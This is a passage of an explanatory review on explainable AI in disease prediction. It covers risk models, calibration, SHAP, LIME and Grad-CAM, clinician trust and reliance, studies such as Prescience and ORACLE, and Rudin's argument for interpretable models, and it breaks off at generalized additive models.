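# Explainable AI for disease prediction: clinician trust and the evidence from systematic reviews

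## Disease-prediction models, explanations and trust

A disease-prediction model is a program, trained on past patients, that estimates whether a person has a disease or will develop it. Doctors have long used simple versions in the form of risk scores. Many newer models come from machine learning, and researchers publish them in large numbers. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites one review that found 606 models for covid-19 alone. Some of these models are black boxes, meaning that a person cannot follow how they get from input to output. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that tries to make such models understandable, often by attaching an explanation to each prediction. An explanation here is any output that shows the user why the model gave its result. The hope in medicine is that a doctor who understands a prediction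 will know when to trust it. Researchers disagree about whether explanations have that effect and whether doctors need them.

### How a model turns records into a risk

Training starts with a table of past patients. Each row holds one person's measurements, called predictors, and the outcome the model should estimate. Xiao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *An XGBoost-based model for detecting undiagnosed type 2 diabetes*, built such a table from check-ups at 12 Chinese hospitals. It covered 11,382 people without a known diabetes diagnosis, of whom 1,308 (11.5%) met the study's criteria for the disease.

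The simplest common method is logistic regression. It multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds the products to a constant, which gives a score $z$. A fixed formula, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of −2.2 becomes 10%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known outcomes as closely as possible.

Xiao and colleagues used XGBoost instead, which replaces the single weighted sum with many decision trees. Each tree sends a patient through a series of yes-or-no splits (fasting glucose above a certain value, age below another) to an end point with a small number attached, and the model adds up these numbers across all the trees. The algorithm builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In tuning, the model performed best with 475 trees, each up to seven splits deep. A person can read one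 such tree but can't keep all 475 in mind, so a model can still be a black box even when its only input is 12 ordinary check-up measurements.

For X-rays and other images, the usual tool is a neural network, which passes pixel values through many layers of weights. Efthimiou and colleagues note that developers often fine-tune an already trained network on the medical images at hand. The network's last step resembles logistic regression because it also converts a score into a number between 0 and 1.

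A flexible model can fit its training patients very well and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore hold back some patients as a test set. External validation is a stricter test, in which researchers, ideally independent ones, run the model on patients from another place or period. In *Development and validation of QDiabetes-2018 risk prediction algorithm*, Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2017) used the records of 8.87 million people to build a score for the ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes. They tested it on 2.63 million people from 363 other English practices, though all the practices contributed to the same database.

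### A patient with a predicted risk of 52%

A hypothetical patient comes to a clinic for a routine check-up, where a model estimates her risk of having undiagnosed type 2 diabetes. Her predicted risk is 52%, compared with an average of 10% among the clinic's patients. The clinic offers further testing to everyone above 20%, so the model's output amounts to advice to test her.

Real screening programmes work in much the same way. NHS Scotland recommends a risk assessment first, then a blood test for those who score high. Public Health England's *NHS Health Check* (2016), a consultation on who should get a blood glucose test, proposed the same threshold, 0.2, for one tool, the Cambridge risk score.

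Choosing the threshold is a medical judgment that weighs missed cases against unneeded tests. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a threshold of 20% corresponds to odds of one to four, so a clinic using it accepts up to four unneeded tests for every case it finds. Public Health England estimated that, of 1.5 million people checked in a year, about 577,000 would score above 0.2, and a blood test would confirm diabetes, or raised blood sugar short of diabetes, in roughly one in four of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.125 would add nearly 200,000 tests and find about 30,000 more people with one of these conditions.

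### Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and calibration

Once a threshold divides patients into high and low risk, researchers can compare those groups with the patients' actual diagnoses. Van Calster and colleagues did this in 894 women for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, was therefore 95%. It also raised false alarms for 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, was therefore 64%.

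Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the true diagnosis, which the doctor does not yet know. A doctor looking at a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who turn out to have the disease. For ADNEX it was 414 out of 578, or 72%. That figure depends heavily on how common the disease is, and nearly half of these women had cancer. In a population where one person in ten has the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 23%.

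The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick person a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, and calculating it requires no threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91, and the diabetes model of Xiao and colleagues reached 0.77 on 1,026 people held out for testing.

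AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, so it can be high even when the predicted probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from a model by 100 would not change its AUROC. The invented patient's 52% would become 0.52%, and the clinic would send her home without a test, even though her rank would be the same. Checking calibration would reveal this error, because it compares predicted risks with what happened. In a well-calibrated model, about 52 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 52% have diabetes. ADNEX ranked the women well, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied.

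Clinicians who read only the AUROC can be misled. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models for cancer doctors, advises against clinical use of a model that has a high AUROC but is poorly calibrated and offers no net benefit over existing practice. Xiao and colleagues did not assess calibration, so a doctor could not safely assume that a 52% prediction from their model meant a real risk of 52 in 100.

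### What she and her doctor might want explained

The patient may want to know why her figure is five times the average, whether it could be a mistake, and how she can lower it. Her doctor wants to know which of her results raised the figure, whether they fit the rest of her history, and whether somebody entered her weight in the wrong units. The doctor also wants to know how sure the model is and how well it works for patients like her.

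Some of these questions don't affect the next step. The threshold for testing is 20%, so the patient at 52% will get the test unless an explanation reveals an error of more than 30 percentage points. For a patient at 21%, a small correction could change the decision.

For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that predicts which of four treatments suits a patient. The psychologists valued a display of the model's uncertainty, a list of the factors for and against each prediction, and scores in a format they knew from their own questionnaires. They also wanted continuing data on how well the model performed, which is a request for validation more than for explanation. Because the study used interviews and synthetic patient records, it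 is much better evidence of what these clinicians liked than of how they would decide.

### Kinds of explanation

If the invented patient's 52% came from a logistic regression with a handful of predictors, her doctor could recalculate it from the model's weights and her results. Such a model is inherently interpretable, meaning it is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. Explaining a prediction from 475 trees or a neural network requires applying a second method to the trained model, and the output of that method is called a post-hoc explanation. Well-known methods include SHAP and LIME, which give each input a share of the prediction, and Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image that most influenced the prediction.

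Explanations also differ in scope. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which describe the model's general logic. Xiao and colleagues give a global explanation when they report that fasting glucose accounts for 50.6% of their model's predictive gain. That share need not apply to an individual patient, since someone with normal glucose may have a high predicted risk because of age and weight.

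A local explanation of the 52% could take several forms:

- An attribution would divide the 42 points between the average and her own risk among her measurements. On an image, the same kind of explanation appears as a heatmap.
- A counterfactual explanation would state the smallest change in her results that would bring the prediction below 20%.
- An example-based explanation would show past patients with similar results.
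- A concept-based explanation would use a term that clinicians already know, such as the irregular border of a mole, and so suits images better than her check-up data.

Any of these explanations can convince a doctor and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, suggests that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that users can come to believe in a rationale that the model does not follow. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking users, but faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly and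 the indirect tests rest on differing assumptions.

In the diabetes model, creatinine, a marker of kidney function, ranked second in importance at 6.6%. Xiao and colleagues link this to the kidney damage that diabetes causes, which raises creatinine. The explanation is medically reasonable, but in their training data high creatinine was slightly rarer among people with diabetes (3.5%) than among the others (4.0%). The trees did use creatinine, perhaps in combination with other measurements, but the kidney explanation describes the disease and may have little to do with how the model uses creatinine.

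### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a user's attitude toward the model, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the model's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that reliance may not match trust, since a person may distrust a system and still have to follow it, or trust it highly without checking whether it is right. Patients need appropriate reliance from their doctors, which means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

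| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice even when it is wrong, leads to over-reliance. An explanation that raises doctors' trust whether or not the model is right would lead them to follow its correct advice more often, which helps patients, and its wrong advice more often, which harms them.

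Applying the table to a risk estimate takes some care. If the invented patient turns out not to have diabetes, that does not make the 52% estimate wrong, because about 48 of every 100 patients given that estimate by a well-calibrated model will not have diabetes. The advice to test her may have been sound either way. Experiments mostly avoid this difficulty by using cases with a known correct answer.

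The table also leaves out what the doctor would have done alone. If her doctor had already decided on the test, agreement with the model is not evidence that the model influenced the decision. Researchers in 20 of the 22 studies therefore had participants decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Ten studies used measures that count only the cases where the person's first decision and the advice conflict. One is how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and the other is how often people who were right at first kept their decision despite wrong advice. Most of this work used novices, so its measures apply to medicine more readily than its results do.

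### How a systematic review works

Single experiments on explanations are often small, so much of the debate rests on systematic reviews, which find and select studies by rules stated in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues, for example, searched PubMed and Web of Science on 23 March 2023 for work on explainable AI in health care and had 778 records after removing duplicates. Two reviewers screened these, and a third helped to settle disagreements. To be included, a study had to be empirical, use explanations of a machine-learning model, measure trust and have practising clinicians as participants. The team read 48 papers in full and included ten.

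The team then rated each study's risk of bias, meaning how far its design could have distorted its result. Cochrane, whose handbook guides much of medical reviewing, distinguishes bias from imprecision. Imprecision is random error, which larger samples reduce, while bias is systematic error that would still give the wrong answer on average if the same flawed study were repeated many times. If doctors in a trial of explanations know which answer the researchers hope for, recruiting a thousand more doctors will not remove the resulting bias.

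The last step is to combine the results. When studies measure the same thing in comparable ways, reviewers can pool them in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise studies. Otherwise, many use vote counting, which tallies how many studies found a benefit. Rosenbacke and colleagues sorted their ten studies by whether trust rose, did not change or varied. In such a tally, a study of two physicians counts as much as a study of 295, and a small study can easily miss a real effect and be counted as finding none. In the Cochrane handbook chapter *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2019) reject vote counting based on statistical significance as unacceptable.

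### Four views on how a model earns trust

Kelly and colleagues describe two sources of trust in a model. Its reasoning may match what the user expects, or it may have performed well in past evaluations. Four views on diagnostic models differ over which source matters and how to achieve it. The first is that developers should keep the most accurate model, even if it is a black box, and add post-hoc explanations so that doctors can check its predictions. The second favors an inherently interpretable model for decisions this serious, because a post-hoc explanation can misrepresent the model. The third is that doctors should trust a model for the reason they trust many drugs, because careful testing in patients has shown that it works, and do without explanations of single predictions. The fourth, more recent view starts from the decision the doctor has to make and designs explanations to improve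 it, which includes helping the doctor notice when the model is wrong.

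## The view that explaining a black box earns clinicians' trust

Supporters of post-hoc explanation argue that if a complex model finds more disease than a simple one, a hospital that rejects it for being hard to interpret will miss patients it could have helped. They would therefore keep the complex model and explain its predictions. They expect doctors to trust and use the model if they can check the explanations against what they know about the patient.

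Lundberg, Nair and colleagues gave an early version of this argument in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017). They built Prescience, a system that predicts low blood oxygen (hypoxaemia) during an operation. They wrote that developers of clinical models were choosing simple linear models, and losing accuracy, because complex ones were so hard to interpret. They argued that their explanation method "eliminates the typical accuracy vs. interpretability tradeoff".

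Reasons can also make a prediction easier to act on. Lundberg and colleagues show a patient whose odds of low oxygen are 2.4 times the usual. Their display breaks this down into factors that multiply together: 1.9 for a high body mass index (weight relative to height), 1.4 for a low tidal volume (the gas exhaled with each breath), 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else. The anaesthetist can't change the patient's weight during the operation but can often adjust the breathing. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) write in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that a clinician who gets only a probability can trust it blindly or ignore it.

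Explanations can also reveal faults that performance figures miss. When Lundberg and colleagues looked at which inputs mattered most, they found that predictions made before surgery depended partly on which of two hospitals the patient was in. One was a major trauma centre, whose patients were more prone to low oxygen. An AUROC does not show this dependence, and a model that relies on the hospital's identity may do badly at a third hospital. Because the explanation method is separate from the model, developers can also swap in a better model without changing the display that doctors have learned to read.

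For this to work, the explanation must be faithful to the model, which a later section examines, and doctors must be able to use it to tell good predictions from bad ones. Whether they can depends a good deal on what the explanation methods calculate.

### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the inputs

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. An input's share is how much the prediction changes when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known.

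Suppose the model that gave the invented patient her 52% uses only her fasting glucose, BMI and age. The software first calculates the model's average predicted risk using only some of these facts about her. For glucose alone, for example, it keeps her glucose result, fills in BMI and age from other patients, and averages the predictions.

| Facts known about the patient | Average predicted risk |
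|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Glucose | 30% |
| BMI | 16% |
| Age | 14% |
| Glucose and BMI | 46% |
| Glucose and age | 36% |
| BMI and age | 20% |
| All three | 52% |

If glucose is added first, it raises the predicted risk from 10% to 30%, a gain of 20 points. If it is added last, after BMI and age, it raises the risk from 20% to 52%, a gain of 32 points. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley calculation averages the gain over all six possible orders.

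| Order in which the facts become known | Glucose adds | BMI adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, BMI, age | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Glucose, age, BMI | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| BMI, glucose, age | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| BMI, age, glucose | 32 | 6 | 4 |
| Age, glucose, BMI | 22 | 16 | 4 |
| Age, BMI, glucose | 32 | 6 | 4 |
| **Average** | **26** | **11** | **5** |

The shares are +26, +11 and +5 points, which add up to the 42 points between the average of 10% and her 52%. Vimbi, Shaffi and Mahmud (2024), in *Interpreting artificial intelligence models*, give the general formula for the share $\phi_i$ of input $i$:

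$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$. For glucose the sum is $\frac{1}{3}\cdot20+\frac{1}{6}\cdot30+\frac{1}{6}\cdot22+\frac{1}{3}\cdot32=26$. Vimbi and colleagues set $v$ to zero when nothing is known, so the shares would add up to the whole prediction. In a clinic the starting point is the average patient's prediction, here 10%.

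When inputs act together, SHAP splits the extra effect of the combination equally between them. In the example, glucose alone adds 20 points and BMI alone adds 6, but the two together add 36, so SHAP gives each half of the extra 10 points. Glucose and age split another 2 points in the same way, which brings glucose's total to 20 + 5 + 1 = 26.

This rule for dividing the points has four properties. The shares add up to the total. Two inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares. An input that never changes the prediction gets nothing. If a model is the sum of smaller models, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those models. The Shapley rule is the only one with all four properties, which is the main reason researchers regard SHAP as more principled than a rough ranking of inputs.

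The amount of computation grows quickly because the number of groups doubles with every input. Three inputs make 8 groups, the 12 check-up measurements used by Xiao and colleagues make 4,096, and the 3,905 inputs that Prescience uses during surgery make far more than any computer could list, so software relies on shortcuts. For models built from decision trees, a version called TreeSHAP calculates the shares one tree at a time and then adds them up.

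### What a doctor may conclude from the shares

The patient's doctor may conclude that her glucose result moved this model's prediction more than her BMI and age did. This is useful because the prediction would be much less reliable if she had eaten before the blood test or if somebody had mistyped the result. If a contribution made no medical sense, such as a high BMI lowering the predicted risk, the doctor would have reason to check the data or doubt the model.

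The doctor can't conclude that the patient would cut her risk by 11 points if she lost weight. The 11 points are an average over the different orders in which her features can be added to the model. Removing only her BMI lowers the prediction by 16 points, from 52% to 36%, but an unknown BMI is different from a healthy one. To learn what the model would predict at a healthy BMI, the doctor would have to run it again with that value, as a counterfactual explanation does.

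Even the rerun would describe the model, not the effect of losing weight. People with a lower BMI in the training data may also eat differently, exercise more or have fewer other illnesses, and the model cannot separate these factors. *Explainable Ensemble Boosting Framework for Chronic Disease Risk Prediction* (Ganie, 2026) applies SHAP and LIME to models for diabetes, heart disease and lung cancer, and interprets the results as contributions to predictions, not as evidence of causes.

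The Prescience model predicted a higher risk of low blood oxygen when patients were breathing a high concentration of oxygen. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that confounding could explain this pattern. The likely reason is that anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients who are already in difficulty. Someone who thought the extra oxygen caused the risk would turn it down for those patients.

Overlapping inputs cause another problem. Wang and colleagues warn that when two measurements carry much the same information, such as creatinine and the kidney function estimate calculated from it, SHAP can divide the credit between them arbitrarily. If the clinic's model also used waist size, the patient's 11 points for BMI might become 6 for BMI and 5 for waist. A doctor who skimmed the list could then think weight mattered no more than age.

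The shares also depend on the comparison group. Compared with people who have high glucose, whose average risk might be 30%, she would be only 22 points above average, and glucose would account for few of those points, though her prediction would still be 52%. The shares also don't show whether 52% is right, because they add up the same way even when the model is badly calibrated.

### LIME: imitating the model near one patient

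LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, leaves the black box as it is and fits a simple model that imitates it for patients similar to this one. It works in five steps:

1. Create many variations of the patient by changing or hiding some of her measurements.
2. Run the black box on every variation and record its predictions.
3. Give each variation a weight, which is larger the closer the variation is to the real patient.
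4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to these predictions, so that errors on close variations count most.
5. Read the explanation from the simple model's weights.

In the notation of Vimbi and colleagues, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the patient, $z$ is one variation, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which of her facts the variation keeps. $D$ is the distance between the variation and the patient, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation short. With 12 inputs, for example, LIME might report only five.

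Suppose the eight rows of the patient's table serve as a small set of variations, and each hidden fact cuts a variation's weight to a quarter. The best-fitting sum then gives glucose about 30 points, BMI 14 and age 6. These add up to about 49 rather than 42 because LIME doesn't require the points to match the gap from the average. The simple model predicts 51.5%, so it imitates the black box well for this patient. If all eight variations counted equally, glucose, BMI and age would get 26, 11 and 5 points, and the simple model would predict only 49%.

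Both sets of numbers are correct LIME explanations of the same prediction. They differ because of the width, which is set by the user or the software's defaults. Ordinary LIME also draws its variations at random, so two runs on one patient can give different answers. Wang and colleagues think this instability makes LIME a poor fit for high-stakes decisions, but they see a use for it in exploratory research because it is quick. The order of the three inputs stays the same throughout for the invented patient, so a doctor who only wants to know what to double-check would lose little. But any points the doctor quoted to her would depend on a software setting.

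### Grad-CAM: marking the regions of an image

SHAP and LIME can explain images if the software treats patches of pixels as inputs. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works only on images and similar data, and only with convolutional neural networks. Such a network scans an image for small patterns and records, in a set of grids called feature maps, how strongly each learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM usually takes the last set of these maps and combines them into a heatmap:

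$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

$A^k_{ij}$ is the strength of pattern $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$, and $y$ is the network's score for the disease. The gradient $\partial y/\partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how much the score would change if the pattern were slightly stronger there. Averaging the gradient over all $Z$ grid positions gives each pattern's map one weight, $\alpha_k$. The method then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero, enlarges the result and lays it over the image in colour.

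Suppose a heatmap for a chest X-ray combines only two feature maps. One responds to hazy patches and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to rib edges and has a weight of −0.2. Where their strengths are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.8 and the heatmap lights up. Where they are 0 and 5, the sum is −1, which is set to 0, so the heatmap stays blank.

The heatmap shows a doctor roughly where the evidence for the disease was. If the colour sits on a label or a chest tube, the network has probably learned something other than the disease, and Wang and colleagues value heatmaps for exposing such mistakes. But the method removes negative values, so a region that counted against the disease looks the same as one that made no difference. The grid is also coarse, with only 7 by 7 cells in many networks, so each cell covers a sizeable block of the X-ray. A bright patch over the lower lung doesn't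 show whether the network responded to fluid, a scar or the shadow of the heart. Doctors have to infer that themselves, and they may well infer the finding they expected.

### Which methods researchers use

Alkhanbouli, Almadhaani and colleagues (2025), in *The role of explainable artificial intelligence in disease prediction*, reviewed how researchers explain disease-prediction models. They searched Scopus, PubMed and Web of Science for work published from 2018 to 2023, found 76 articles and kept 30, of which 22 came from the last two years. The diseases included diabetes, stroke, leukaemia and Parkinson's disease. One study applied SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM to a network that classifies chest X-rays as covid-19, pneumonia or tuberculosis.

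Alkhanbouli and colleagues report that SHAP accounted for 38% of publications, LIME for 26% and Grad-CAM for 5%. These percentages fit better as shares of all the methods used, since several studies used more than one. In the review's table, 16 of the 30 studies used SHAP or a package built on it, 11 used LIME, and 22 used at least one of the two.

The selection of studies is hard to follow. The team excluded 46 articles but gave reasons for only 32: 12 were off topic, 8 did not appear in Scopus or PubMed, 7 were conference papers, 3 were not in English and 2 contained no results. For two of the studies it kept, the table lists the explanation method only as "XAI". The team also left out explanations written by large language models, a limitation it acknowledges and attributes to the period the review covered. The review is therefore a guide to practice up to 2023 and has little bearing on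 newer tools that explain predictions in prose.

A separate 2025 review of explainable AI in chronic disease care found the same order of popularity. Across its 58 studies, SHAP accounted for 46.5% of the methods, LIME for 25.8% and Grad-CAM for 12.0%. The two reviews selected studies differently, so the popularity of SHAP and LIME is probably real. Prediction made up 86.2% of the applications, few studies covered treatment or long-term management, and none used a randomised design.

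However, the popularity of SHAP and LIME among developers is weak evidence that explanations earn clinicians' trust. Both methods are free to download and work with almost any model, which is reason enough for a research team to use them in a paper. Alkhanbouli and colleagues recommend both to developers who struggle to make complex models understandable to users. But they report no test in which users understood a model better with SHAP or LIME, and they mention that clinicians have had difficulty understanding the output of explainable models.

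### A diabetes app from the review

One of the 30 studies is close to the invented patient's case. In *Diabetes prediction using machine learning and explainable AI techniques*, Tasin, Nabil and colleagues (2022) built a website and a phone app that predict diabetes. Alkhanbouli and colleagues present the work as an example of explanation in practical health care.

The team combined 768 records from the Pima Indian dataset, a public collection that many diabetes studies use, with measurements from 203 women who worked at a textile factory in Bangladesh. The factory data had no insulin results, so the team estimated them with a model trained on the Pima records. The team then compared nine kinds of model and chose XGBoost, which classified 81% of the test cases correctly and had an AUROC of 0.84.

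This study gives mixed support to the view's first premise, that the black box is more accurate. Logistic regression classified only 75% correctly but had the same AUROC as the chosen model, 0.84. When the team balanced the training data with a different technique, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.88, the highest of all nine models. The chosen model's accuracy is also uncertain, because a table comparing the work with earlier studies lists it as 88.5% without explaining the difference.

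Tasin and colleagues show LIME's explanation for one person whom the model correctly classified as diabetic, with 80% confidence. The reasons were a glucose level above 140.25 and more than six pregnancies. Doctors diagnose diabetes from blood glucose, so they would learn little from the first reason. The second is more interesting, but LIME doesn't show whether pregnancies matter in themselves or because women who have had many are usually older.

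Sixteen volunteers, all women, then rated the app's features on a scale of 1 to 10. The diabetes prediction scored 8.40 and a daily diet chart scored 8. The study shows that developers can add LIME and SHAP to a diabetes model, but it gives no evidence about trust because the team reports no rating of the explanations and no test with clinicians.

Other developers have designed tools for clinicians themselves. *A Mobile App That Addresses Interpretability Challenges in Machine Learning–Based Diabetes Predictions* describes an app in which health care providers enter a patient's examination results, symptoms and family history, and receive a predicted risk with an explanation in everyday language and figures. A busy doctor can understand this with less effort than a list of Shapley values.

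### Anaesthetists and low blood oxygen

Prescience provides much better evidence for the view, because Lundberg and colleagues tested it with doctors. They trained a tree-based model on records from two hospitals, using data from 53,126 operations in all, and defined low blood oxygen as a saturation of 92% or less. Five practising anaesthetists then watched replays of recorded operations. In 198 tasks they estimated, before the operation began, the risk that oxygen would fall at any point. In 523 others they estimated the risk for the next five minutes. Each anaesthetist had Prescience's help on about half of the tasks, and nobody judged the same case twice. The AUROCs were:

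| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen at any point in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Low oxygen in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The improvements are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of these events, they could anticipate 30% with Prescience, or about 2.4 million more a year in the United States. The estimate depends on the assumed 15%, and on doctors in a busy operating theatre improving as much as those who watched replays.

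It is much less clear that the explanations caused the gain. The anaesthetists saw the risk score and the explanations together, and no group saw the score alone. The model had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.60 for the doctors on their own, so the score could have improved their predictions without the explanations.

The last column shows that the anaesthetists did worse with Prescience's help than Prescience did by itself. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that doctors who moved their estimate away from the model's were more likely to be wrong than right. The doctors in this experiment may have caught some of the model's errors, but on average they would have done better to copy its score. This is a further difficulty for the view that a doctor who sees the reasons can catch the model's mistakes.

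The study measured predictions, so it gives no direct evidence about trust or about what the anaesthetists would have done for the patients. Lundberg and colleagues called their work an initial attempt and asked for trials during live operations. The University of Washington's announcement of the journal version, *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018), said that the team would refine the system and its interface before hospitals could use it.

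### Later tests in anaesthesia

*Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for a later, larger test of the same idea, a randomised trial called ORACLE at a hospital in St Louis. Anaesthesia clinicians in a remote monitoring room review operations in progress and rate each patient's risk of death within 30 days and of acute kidney injury, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. Software randomly assigns each review to be done with or without access to a display of the model's predicted probabilities, the inputs that contributed most and their Shapley values.

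The models were good, with AUROCs of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury on held-out patients. The team planned for 5,300 reviews to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.07 in the clinicians' AUROC, less than half the gain Lundberg and colleagues saw in their first task. The trial report, *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024), concluded that the assistance did not improve the clinicians' performance. According to *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a 2026 review, the clinicians had anchored to their own predictions. In the reliance table, that would be under-reliance on usually good advice.

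The contrast with Prescience has several possible causes. Lundberg's anaesthetists had little basis for their own predictions, since an AUROC of 0.60 is not far above chance. They were also in an experiment, whereas the ORACLE clinicians were reviewing real patients during a working day. ORACLE deserves more weight on whether a score with Shapley values helps in practice, because it was randomised, far larger and closer to ordinary care.

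A smaller experiment from 2021 had a more favourable result: anaesthetists predicted low blood pressure in the recovery room better after seeing a model's predictions. They also doubted the model when its predictions and the features behind them clashed with their clinical judgment, which is the kind of checking that supporters of the view hope for. This helps patients only if the doubt falls mostly on wrong predictions, since a doctor who rejects every surprising prediction will also reject correct ones they would have learned from.

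None of these experiments shows whether the explanation adds anything beyond the score. Testing that requires a comparison group of clinicians who see the same score without its reasons, and neither Prescience's test nor ORACLE had one. Wang and colleagues, who searched the anaesthesia literature up to March 2026, found no prospective trial that compared AI with explanations against AI alone on outcomes around surgery.

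## The view that the model itself should be readable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should restrict the form of a model from the start, so that a doctor can follow the calculation itself, rather than keep a black box and add an explanation to it. She thinks a readable model usually won't find less disease than a black box.

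### Why a separate explanation can misstate the model

Rudin argues that if a separate explanation matched the black box for every patient, it would be the same model in readable form, so the hospital could discard the black box. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some patients, and the doctor doesn't know which ones. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, one in ten gets a wrong explanation.

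An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is from criminal justice, where models predict new arrests from age and past offences. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model built to explain the first could reproduce its predictions using race, even though the first never used it. Similarly, an explanation of a diabetes model could list BMI as the reason for a patient's risk when the model had used only waist size.

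Rudin's argument works best against methods like LIME, which fit a simpler model to imitate the original. SHAP answers a narrower question exactly: how much each input moved the prediction. That may be all a doctor needs to catch a mistyped glucose result. Rudin's argument shows that an explanation can't stand in for the whole model, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless.

Rudin also argues that doctors know things that are not in the database, such as a course of steroid tablets that began last month. If they can read the model, they can see whether it already counts the steroids. Her other practical argument is that scores with more inputs are more likely to be affected by typing errors. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error, compared with about 5% of forms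 for a score with five inputs.

### Points-based scores

The most familiar readable model in medicine is the points-based score, which gives points for facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk. It is a logistic regression with few inputs and whole-number weights. A hypothetical score for undiagnosed diabetes might give 2 points for high fasting glucose, 1 for a BMI of 30 or more and 1 for an age of 60 or more.

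| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of diabetes | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

If the invented patient is 55, with high glucose and a BMI above 30, she has 3 points and a risk of 50%. The doctor can work this out without a computer. But the score is coarse. It can give only five risk values, and a 35-year-old with the same glucose and BMI would also get 50%.

Physicians have written hundreds of such scores by hand. Rudin and colleagues developed an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that sets the points from data. It tries whole numbers from −10 to 10 for each input, measures how well the resulting risks fit the known outcomes, and adds a fixed penalty for every input that gets points, so an input enters the score only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is easier, but Rudin reports that the resulting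 scores tend to be less accurate. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before the algorithm helped him finish a score.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) is more flexible. It replaces each fixed number of points with a curve, so that risk can stay flat up to a certain glucose level and then rise steeply. For a yes-or-no outcome such as diabetes, the formula is

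$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots$$

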